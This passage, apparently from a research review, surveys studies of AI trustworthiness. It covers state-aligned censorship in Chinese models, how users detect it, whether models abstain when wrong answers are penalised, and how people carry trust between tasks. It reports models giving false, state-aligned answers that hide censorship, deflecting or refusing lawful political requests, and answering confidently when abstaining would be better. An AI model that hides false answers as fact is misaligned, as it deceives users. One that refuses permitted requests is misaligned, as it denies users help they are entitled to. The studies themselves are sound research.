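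Alibaba's Qwen models seem to have moved in this direction on their own. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to describe photographs or introduce people and events. They counted a reply as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's account against the documented facts, for example by calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Over four generations of Qwen models, the share of state-aligned replies rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4%, then 33.0%. The share of refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, then 2.0%, then 4.6%.

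Four models of differing size and design can't establish a trend. Human experts also agreed only moderately on which answers were state-aligned. But the automated judge missed more than half of the answers that most experts marked as state-aligned, so the true shares of such answers may be higher. There is clearer evidence that state-aligned answers are harder to detect than refusals, since a search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of refusals but less than 5% of state-aligned answers.

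How often a censored model warns the user by refusing to answer depends on the questions. Pan and Xu used 145 questions on Chinese politics, without selecting for ones that models answer falsely. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22%. One Chinese model in the study described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt that description.

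### Finding the boundary from outside

**Models from different developers.** A user can put the same question to models from developers who answer to different governments, or ask one model to check another's answer. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 90% of Qwen3-32B's untruthful answers and 6% of its truthful ones. These figures leave out answers that were hard to classify, so it would probably catch a smaller share of untruthful answers in ordinary use. Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. Models that learned from the same sources can also share an error.

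It can also be hard to know who made the model behind a product, and the product's name doesn't show whether the model has inherited censorship. Developers build products on Qwen and DeepSeek, sometimes by distillation, which means training another model on their output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. But Casademunt and colleagues excluded one such model, built on Meta's Llama, because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

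A second developer may not be necessary. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. That gives a catch rate *r* of about 0.8 in the checking rule, far higher than asking the same question again achieved in MASK. The wording of the question matters, though. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last response was inaccurate, it reported a problem after only 21% of untruthful answers and after 52% of truthful ones.

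Yang and colleagues found that Chinese models gave state-aligned replies in 18.7% of cases when asked in Chinese and 7.1% when asked in English. A difference between languages can therefore reveal a problem. But the two non-Chinese models also gave more state-aligned replies in Chinese (6.4%) than in English (1.6%), so a difference doesn't prove that a developer censored the model. Consistent answers don't rule out censorship either, since a model may have learned to give the official account in both languages.

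The language of a request also affects how a model evades it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked four Chinese models for help with lawful political activity. When the models didn't help, they mostly refused outright in English but often deflected in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese answers and 2% of the English ones. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

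A user can test a model by asking about easily verified facts near the subject, such as when a dissident went to prison. A false answer is good evidence that the subject is censored, but a few correct answers are weak evidence that it isn't. Even on the questions where it did worst, Qwen3-32B would have about a 10% chance of answering five random ones without contradicting a fact. The chance would be higher on easier questions near the subject.

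Researchers can check for censorship without an answer key by asking a model the same question about different places. Liu and colleagues wrote requests that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. One of them, Kimi, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in Chinese cities. However, this test only detects unwillingness to help, so a model that answers every version fluently could still be lying in one of them.

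Users may misjudge which requests a model restricts, for example by assuming that praise for the government is safe and criticism is not. Averaged over all three kinds of place, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organize people in *support* of the government, compared with 42% of requests to express criticism without organizing anyone. A user who tested only a few critical opinions could miss much of what the models restrict.

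### Models from other countries

American models also treat some subjects differently. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a democracy, with Washington and Atlanta as the example cities. This gap is much smaller than the one in the Chinese models. The experiment measured whether models would help with political activity, not whether they made false statements.

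A government can also influence models that it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. When asked about a country's government in that country's language, American commercial models answered more favourably if its media were less free. This is a correlation, but an experiment supports the explanation that state media in the training data is partly responsible. After an older Llama model was trained further on just 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. A favourable answer may still be true, and a model trained on slanted accounts may believe what it says.

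In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change the output. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but in their main example its normal answer was balanced. The method can suggest where to look, but most of the features it identifies don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

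None of these experiments shows an American model denying facts it demonstrably knows about as often as Qwen or DeepSeek do, but they don't rule it out. Casademunt and colleagues searched 960 questions for Qwen3-32B's worst answers. Their answer key came from an OpenAI model, with a Google model as fact-checker, so a falsehood that American models shared would have passed as correct. A fair comparison would need an equally determined search for an American model's worst subjects, with an answer key from independent sources.

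## Whether models answer more cautiously when errors cost more

Even without pressure or censorship, a model can mislead by presenting a guess as fact. If it took the user's stakes into account, it would need more confidence to answer a question about a medicine dose than one about a film's release year. Researchers test this by telling models the penalty for a wrong answer and counting how often the models decline to answer.

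### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *λ* points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's probability of being right is *q*, it can expect to earn *q* − (1 − *q*)*λ* by answering. This is zero or more when

*q* ≥ *λ*/(1 + *λ*),

so the model should answer only when its confidence reaches that level. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains (*λ* = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% when *λ* is 9 and to 99% when *λ* is 99. A model that is 95% sure gains 0.90 points on average by answering at the lowest of these penalties and 0.50 at the middle one, but loses 4 points at the highest. It knows exactly as much in all three cases.

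Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases. It is the checking rule applied to the model, which avoids the risk of an error by giving up the point a correct answer would earn. The same threshold applies to a whole set of answers. A model that answers some questions and declines the rest scores higher than one that declines everything only if more than *λ*/(1 + *λ*) of its answers are right.

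### Penalties that barely change behaviour

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used this scoring rule in a test called RiskEval. They told ten models what they would gain for a right answer, lose for a wrong one and get for replying "ABSTAIN", then asked for a best answer and a confidence level. They varied only the penalty in the prompt, up to 100 points. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the hardest of the three. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2.

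Raising the penalty for wrong answers made almost no difference to how often the models abstained. They still answered nearly every question, even when the rule meant they should have abstained on many. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is correct because a penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right.

The results on GPQA show this most clearly, because some models' confidence was fairly accurate there. GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 86% and typically differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. At penalties of 10 or more, the rule requires at least 91% confidence to answer, yet only 16% of the model's decisions matched what the rule prescribed for its stated confidence. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, the figure was 0.5%.

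Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty, and counted the rest as abstentions. The table shows some results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Each score is the average number of points per question divided by 1 + *λ*. A model that got everything wrong would score close to −1, and one that always abstained would score 0.

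| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

All ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano gained the most, mainly because its stated confidence was so low that the rule discarded nearly all its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was far more accurate but often confidently wrong, with a typical gap of 50 points between confidence and accuracy. On the maths problems, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score by discarding correct answers for which the model had understated its confidence.

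The prompt may have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain, because it included the instruction "Provide your best answer" for every model. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, but it kept the request for a best answer, and behaviour hardly changed.

### Why a model may not act on its confidence

Stating a confidence level and deciding whether to answer are separate tasks, and a model can learn one without connecting it to the other. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The penalty *λ* and the threshold are then both zero, so a model should always answer, however unsure it is. A model that learned to do well on such tests would have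 learned to ignore its confidence when deciding whether to answer, even if it could report that confidence accurately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

Another obstacle is that the model must answer the question, estimate its chance of being right and weigh that chance against the penalty, all at once. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, examined where this goes wrong in six models from 2024. In one test with GPQA questions, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lose points. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When Wu and colleagues offered the same payoffs as a gamble without a question, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could recognise that the bet was bad, but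 mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision whether to answer helped when penalties were high. On medical licensing questions with a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.16 to 0.48, where 1 means every answer is right and 0 means the model refuses every question. Listing the same steps within one prompt left the score at 0.17. When penalties were low, separate prompts did slightly worse on average than not mentioning the penalty, because the models refused questions where answering would have raised their expected score.

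Two replies that Wu and colleagues reproduce show how the last step can fail. Both start from 95% confidence and a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer. In one, the model calculates an expected gain of 0.55 points and decides to answer. In the other, it wrongly concludes that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain, although 95% is above the 89% threshold for answering at that penalty.

The confidence a model states may also differ from the confidence that drives its behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than the one it states.

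### The wording of the option to abstain

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to derive it from a penalty. In the version that Moon tested, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A threshold of 75% is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points in Chow's rule, and one of 90% to a penalty of 9.

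Moon's main experiment used 12 open models, taken from successive training stages of four model families. At 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), they were far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each received the same 500 trivia questions under various prompts. The table shows the average share of questions the models declined, with *t* at 75% wherever the prompt stated a threshold.

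| Prompt | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| Request for a short reply, then the rule | 9% |
| The rule in the original wording | 20% |
| The rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

One added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Making the stated threshold stricter, from 50% to 90%, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

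The models were already declining 93% of the questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. They also knew few of the answers, so declining most questions was not unreasonable in itself. But Moon tested four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line in place, and their rates changed by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, models also contradicted themselves across the five thresholds. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% for one model, they declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence can justify.

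Moon tested whether poor confidence estimates were to blame by supplying the estimate. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the rule. On a scale where 1 means that decisions follow the threshold exactly and 0 means that they ignore it, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

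Moon also tried training one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions' caution depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, they answered 1% and 5% of questions, but about 93% when "Keep your reply to a few words" came before the question. A user who wanted a brief reply could unknowingly remove most of the model's caution.

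### Evidence that confidence does guide abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured each model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They adjusted these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on other questions, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other feature they measured. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

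To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues altered confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence of a causal link, but the researchers sorted the questions by how far the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the push may have acted partly on the inclination to abstain as well as on confidence.

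Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and raised that threshold in steps from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often as it rose, but GPT-4o applied it loosely. At a threshold of only 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident. Gemma hardly reacted to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

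Evidence from Kalai and colleagues on more powerful models points the same way. In their 2026 *Nature* case study, which Moon summarizes, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, a better response than Moon's small models gave. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

These findings are compatible with the flat results in RiskEval. Confidence affects which questions a model declines, while the stated stakes have a weaker and less reliable effect on how many it declines. Differences between the prompts probably matter too. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage, told the model to rate its confidence before deciding, and described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Wang and colleagues gave a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold.

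### What "this is high-stakes, be careful" achieves

Users seldom write scoring rules. They are more likely to say that the matter is serious and ask the model to be careful. Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt of this kind when they introduced the fifth option. It included the phrases "Be very careful" and "It's better to be safe than sorry", along with a false statement that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% before.

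Chow's scoring shows when that trade is worthwhile. Answering everything scores an average of 0.637 − 0.363*λ* points per question, and the cautious behaviour scores 0.300 − 0.134*λ*. Caution scores higher once *λ* exceeds about 1.5, but above about 2.2 its score is negative, and the user would do better with no answers. The warning was therefore the best choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer was between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the reward for a right one, a range few people would call high stakes.

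In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a plainer instruction, to say "I don't know" when uncertain, on questions about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of them to answering 29%, and the share of its answers that were false fell from 53% to 22%, but it also gave fewer than half as many correct answers. This still beats abstaining on every question as long as *λ* is below about 3.5. The same instruction made Llama-3-8B decline almost every question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

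In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues ask for a confidence level, add principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announce scores of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept far more of its right answers. Under that scoring, a model should answer only when it is at least 70% confident, but only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. It would have averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it could have got by always abstaining. The announced reward for abstaining influenced behaviour more than anything else in the prompt. Moon interprets the detailed results as showing that offering some reward mattered more than its size.

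The wording of the option to abstain also matters in medicine. *CLEAR* (2026) found that models' willingness to abstain on medical questions depended on whether the option was to reject the answers, admit uncertainty or ask for help. When the researchers added "I don't know" to the possible answers, only 4 of 17 models responded logically.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also have a large effect on how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered abstention in a Gemma model by 32 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention in OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41 points, although the model may have abstained only because it couldn't confirm the claim.

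Wording still affects some newer models. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in seven cases. The agents held back more often when the prompt phrased a legal risk as a warning than when it stated the risk as fact, though the difference was statistically clear only for DeepSeek. None of the experiments with stated penalties or thresholds included models released in late 2026, which may follow such instructions better.

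A user who writes "this is high-stakes, be careful" can therefore expect many models to decline more questions, mostly ones they are less sure of. The warning may also lead a model with a search tool to look things up, which these experiments didn't measure. But the warning contains no threshold, and models follow even explicit thresholds poorly. The answers a model still gives are not much more likely to be true. GPT-4o's were false 31% of the time with the warning and 36% without it, a difference that would rarely change whether an answer needs checking.

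It makes more sense for users to ask a model for an answer and the probability that it is correct, preferably in separate messages, and apply the threshold themselves. The probabilities have to be accurate for the kind of question being asked. Moon adjusted the confidence of one set of models to match their accuracy on general trivia, then applied a 75% threshold to questions that included more obscure facts. The models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none.

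## How people carry trust from one task to another

To apply a threshold, a user needs to know how often a model is right on that kind of question. Most users haven't measured this, so they go by how the same assistant did on other tasks. Someone who liked its corrections to an essay may let it plan a trip. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much such impressions carry over from one task to another.

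### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues had 240 American adults work with what looked like a single AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about images. On each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would be right next time.

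The assistant was a script set to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. Fixing these rates let the researchers compare people's beliefs with the assistant's true accuracy, but the rates don't describe any real model. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a participant starts a task as confident as if the assistant had already given four answers and got three right. The participant's belief is then 75%. If the next answer is wrong, the tally becomes three out of five and the belief should fall to 60%. If it is right, the belief should rise to 80%. In general, the belief should change by

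(*f* − *m*)/(*n*₀ + *t*),

where *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *m* is the belief before the answer, *n*₀ is the number of imaginary earlier answers (four here) and *t* counts the real answers so far, including the new one. The first wrong answer therefore moves the belief by (0 − 0.75)/5, or −15 points. To find *n*₀, the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

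People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The participant in the example would drop to 67.5% instead of 60%. After ten grammar trials with three right answers, Bayes' rule gives 6 out of 14, or 43%. Someone who moved half as far at every step would still estimate 59%, almost twice the true rate.

The estimate of one half may understate how fast people update. It depends on their answers to two hypothetical questions, and fewer than half of the updates had answers that passed the strictest quality checks. Errors in those answers add noise to the prescribed steps, which tends to lower the estimated rate.

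### How much of the belief carried over

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry expectations from one task into another.

Some people think well of AI whatever they are doing, which explains part of this pattern. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Such people would report high beliefs at the end of one task and the start of the next even if nothing carried over. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, a final belief 10 points higher predicted a starting belief just 0.4 points higher in the next task, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison probably underestimates the carryover, because each person changed task only twice and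 the starting belief in the second task also affects the final belief used to predict the starting belief in the third.

The order of the tasks gives better evidence because it was random, so general optimism can't explain its effects. For every 10 points of accuracy in the previous task, people's starting belief in the next task was about 0.9 points higher, which made it about 5 points higher after the 90% task than after the 30% task. This still doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, since the 30% task was always grammar, and something else about checking grammar might have lowered people's starting belief in the next task.

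So the carry-over is probably real but small. By the study's estimate of how belief affects delegation, a 5-point rise in belief would take someone who delegates half of the trials to about 52%. The effect could matter more when a small error in the user's estimate would change the decision. In the earlier checking-rule example, the user should check high-stakes answers once the error rate passes 3%, and an estimate 5 points too low would be enough to make a needed check seem unnecessary.

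### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat resetting trust completely between tasks as the rational benchmark, because an assistant's performance can vary between them. That is right only if ability at one task doesn't help predict ability at another, but for language models it usually helps a good deal. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that a single capability number predicts most scores well, although some models specialise. Claude models, for example, have tended to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and maths.

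Suppose that a user doesn't know how good an assistant is, and that accuracy varies across assistants by the same amount on two tasks. If the correlation between the tasks is 0.79, learning that the assistant is 10 points more accurate than average on the first task should raise the user's expectation for the second by 7.9 points. The carry-over of 3 to 4 points that Biswas and colleagues found would then be too small.

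A correlation of 0.79 is probably too high for someone choosing among today's models, because it comes partly from newer models tending to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main common factor behind the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the mean correlation between four benchmarks fell from 0.90 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.43 among those released after September 2024. With a correlation of 0.43, the rational increase would be 4.3 points, close to the increase people actually made. But the later period has only four models, too few to establish a decline, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample still shows a strong correlation.

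Correlations also don't justify carrying over the percentage itself. The best model on two benchmarks may score 95% on one and 40% on the other. An assistant that does well on images is likely to be good at grammar compared with other assistants, so the user also needs to know how well assistants typically do at grammar. The participants didn't know this. Once the researchers adjusted for the previous task, participants' starting beliefs about grammar, travel and images differed by less than 3 points, while the true rates were 30%, 60% and 90%. This error was far larger than any that carry-over could have caused.

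The design also guaranteed that carrying trust over from one task to the next would mislead participants. Because each participant encountered each accuracy level once, accuracy averaged 45% in the task after the 90% one and 75% in the task after the 30% one. Participants couldn't have known this, so the experiment can't show that they were irrational to expect some consistency.

To show that people carry over too much trust, an experiment would need to draw assistants at random from a realistic range, let people learn how well each one does on one task, and ask how well they expect it to do on another. If people expected assistants that scored 10 points higher on the first task to score 8 points higher on the second, but those assistants averaged only 4 points higher, people would be carrying over too much trust. Another sign would be people keeping their old impression after seeing plenty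 of evidence from the new task.

All these correlations concern accuracy, so they don't show whether honesty carries over. The cases of GLM-5.2 and the censored Chinese models suggest that it often doesn't. If help with algebra raised a user's belief in DeepSeek-R1 by 30 points, carry-over at the rate in the main result would raise the starting belief about its answers on Tibet by 9 to 12 points, an increase that a high correlation between benchmark scores doesn't justify.

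### Signs of too much carry-over

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to the comparison needed. In January 2023, 203 people answered sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of real people, so the AI and human partners had similar strengths and weaknesses.

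Participants nevertheless treated the AI's abilities as much more closely correlated than a person's. Among those who worked with a less accurate AI, estimates fell on all four topics after the first round of feedback, even though the estimates for maths and video games had started too low. After four rounds, the estimates for different topics were still too close together. Participants noticed some differences between topics, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability.

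It can be reasonable to expect an AI's performance to vary less across topics than a person's. According to Krakauer, a single common factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores, compared with 66% in an earlier study of 591 language models. The "AI" in the experiment also combined different models, chosen topic by topic to resemble people. Participants may therefore have started with a sensible assumption that was false here. The fact that they were slow to drop it is better evidence of excessive carry-over, because by then they had seen the AI's scores on every topic.

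In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found a case in which carrying trust from one task to another led to worse decisions. They used easy and hard school maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT 3.5 solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would handle a final batch of each kind.

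When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants gave it both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to people's assumption that an AI finds the same things hard as they do. Someone who sees it solve problems most people can't concludes that it must be better at the easy ones too.

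The experiment had only 117 participants, and the researchers picked success rates that made over-use likely. But participants had 30 trials of each kind to learn from, so lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation. The results also suggest that the product's presentation is partly at fault, and a developer can change that.

The same assumption can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very helpful. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were off topic, such as an answer about baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but the off-topic answers reduced trust by 75% more. Of the parents who saw them, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link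 to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the humanlike mistakes.

### What one answer suggests about another

The studies described so far measured impressions built up over many answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured the effect of a single answer in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic puzzles. They use the term *human generalization function* for the rule by which people form expectations from the answers they have seen.

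For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would make a difference. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

A more capable model can perform worse in practice if people misjudge its limits. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But suppose users correctly use the first only for arithmetic and assume the second can do all three. The first will always be right, while the second will be wrong a third of the time if users ask it about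 each subject equally often.

The researchers used a weighted score to measure how well real models fit people's expectations. If people expect a model to answer a question correctly with probability *b*, the model earns *b* when it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The total is then divided by the highest possible total. The weight *α* sets how much people's doubt about a wrong answer counts. As with the penalty in Chow's rule, an *α* of 1 corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least 50%, and an *α* of 99 to one who requires 99%.

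Suppose people give the model a 70% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and it gets one right. At the 50% threshold the score is (0.7 + 0.3)/2, or 0.5. At the 99% threshold it is (0.7 + 99 × 0.3)/100, or about 0.30, because nearly all the weight is on the wrong answer.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models, four of which appear below.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
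|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

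The numbers support this only weakly. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other. A score of about 0.38 at this threshold means that, for questions the model got wrong, people put the chance of a correct answer at a little over 60%. This figure was only about 2 points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. Anyone who required 99% confidence would not have relied on either model for most of those questions. The score still includes them because it adds up people's beliefs whether or not they reach the threshold.

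GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold is also weak evidence about people's expectations, because a difference in accuracy could account for nearly all of it. If people gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly, whatever the model, a model that was right 79% of the time would score 0.57 and one that was right 36% of the time would score 0.47, which are almost exactly the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca.

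The beliefs used in the scores were also BERT's predictions, based on responses from people who didn't know which model they were judging. Those models are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with current ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may make different ones, and users have had two more years to learn what to expect.

The general problem persisted in later models. Llama-2 70B could work out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then fail on a nearly identical question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites work from 2025 on "potemkin understanding", in which a model defines a concept correctly but fails at something that would be easy for anyone who understood the definition, such as recognising examples.

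### Evidence that people keep tasks apart

The lack of reaction to most pairs of questions is evidence against a single, global level of trust, but it doesn't contradict the carry-over between tasks. One answer about a television comedy should barely affect anyone's expectations about arithmetic, and a change of half a point would round to zero. Ten answers from the same assistant could still add up to a change of a few points.

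Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, argue more directly that people's trust depends on the task. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday jobs. Students rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each job. Trust averaged 3.10 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. Students' ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other job.

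The drop in trust is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 students. But the students also thought the agent had done worst on the email, rating its success at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more on the other jobs, so they may have trusted it less because it performed less well. The study also had only one task of this kind, and the agent sent the message without showing it first, which every student mentioned as a concern. Trust might not have dropped at all if the email tool had included a preview.

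Different averages don't rule out carry-over either. If every student trusted the agent 0.8 points less with email than with files, the students who trusted it most with files could still trust it most with email. Biswas and colleagues measured that kind of link between tasks, but Pochampally and colleagues didn't. The two studies suggest that beliefs about competence may carry over while preferences about control stay specific to the task.

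That suggestion fits the checking rule. An email can't be unsent, so a mistake in one does more harm than a mistake in a schedule that the student can still edit. A student who thought the agent equally reliable at both would be right to want a preview of only the email. The student would want to approve it because of the loss *L*, even while believing that the error rate *p* was the same for both tasks. The researchers classified assignment checking as having the highest stakes of the five tasks, yet trust in it was nearly as high as for the low-stakes ones. The agent only gave advice in that task, and the student could look at the file before handing it in.

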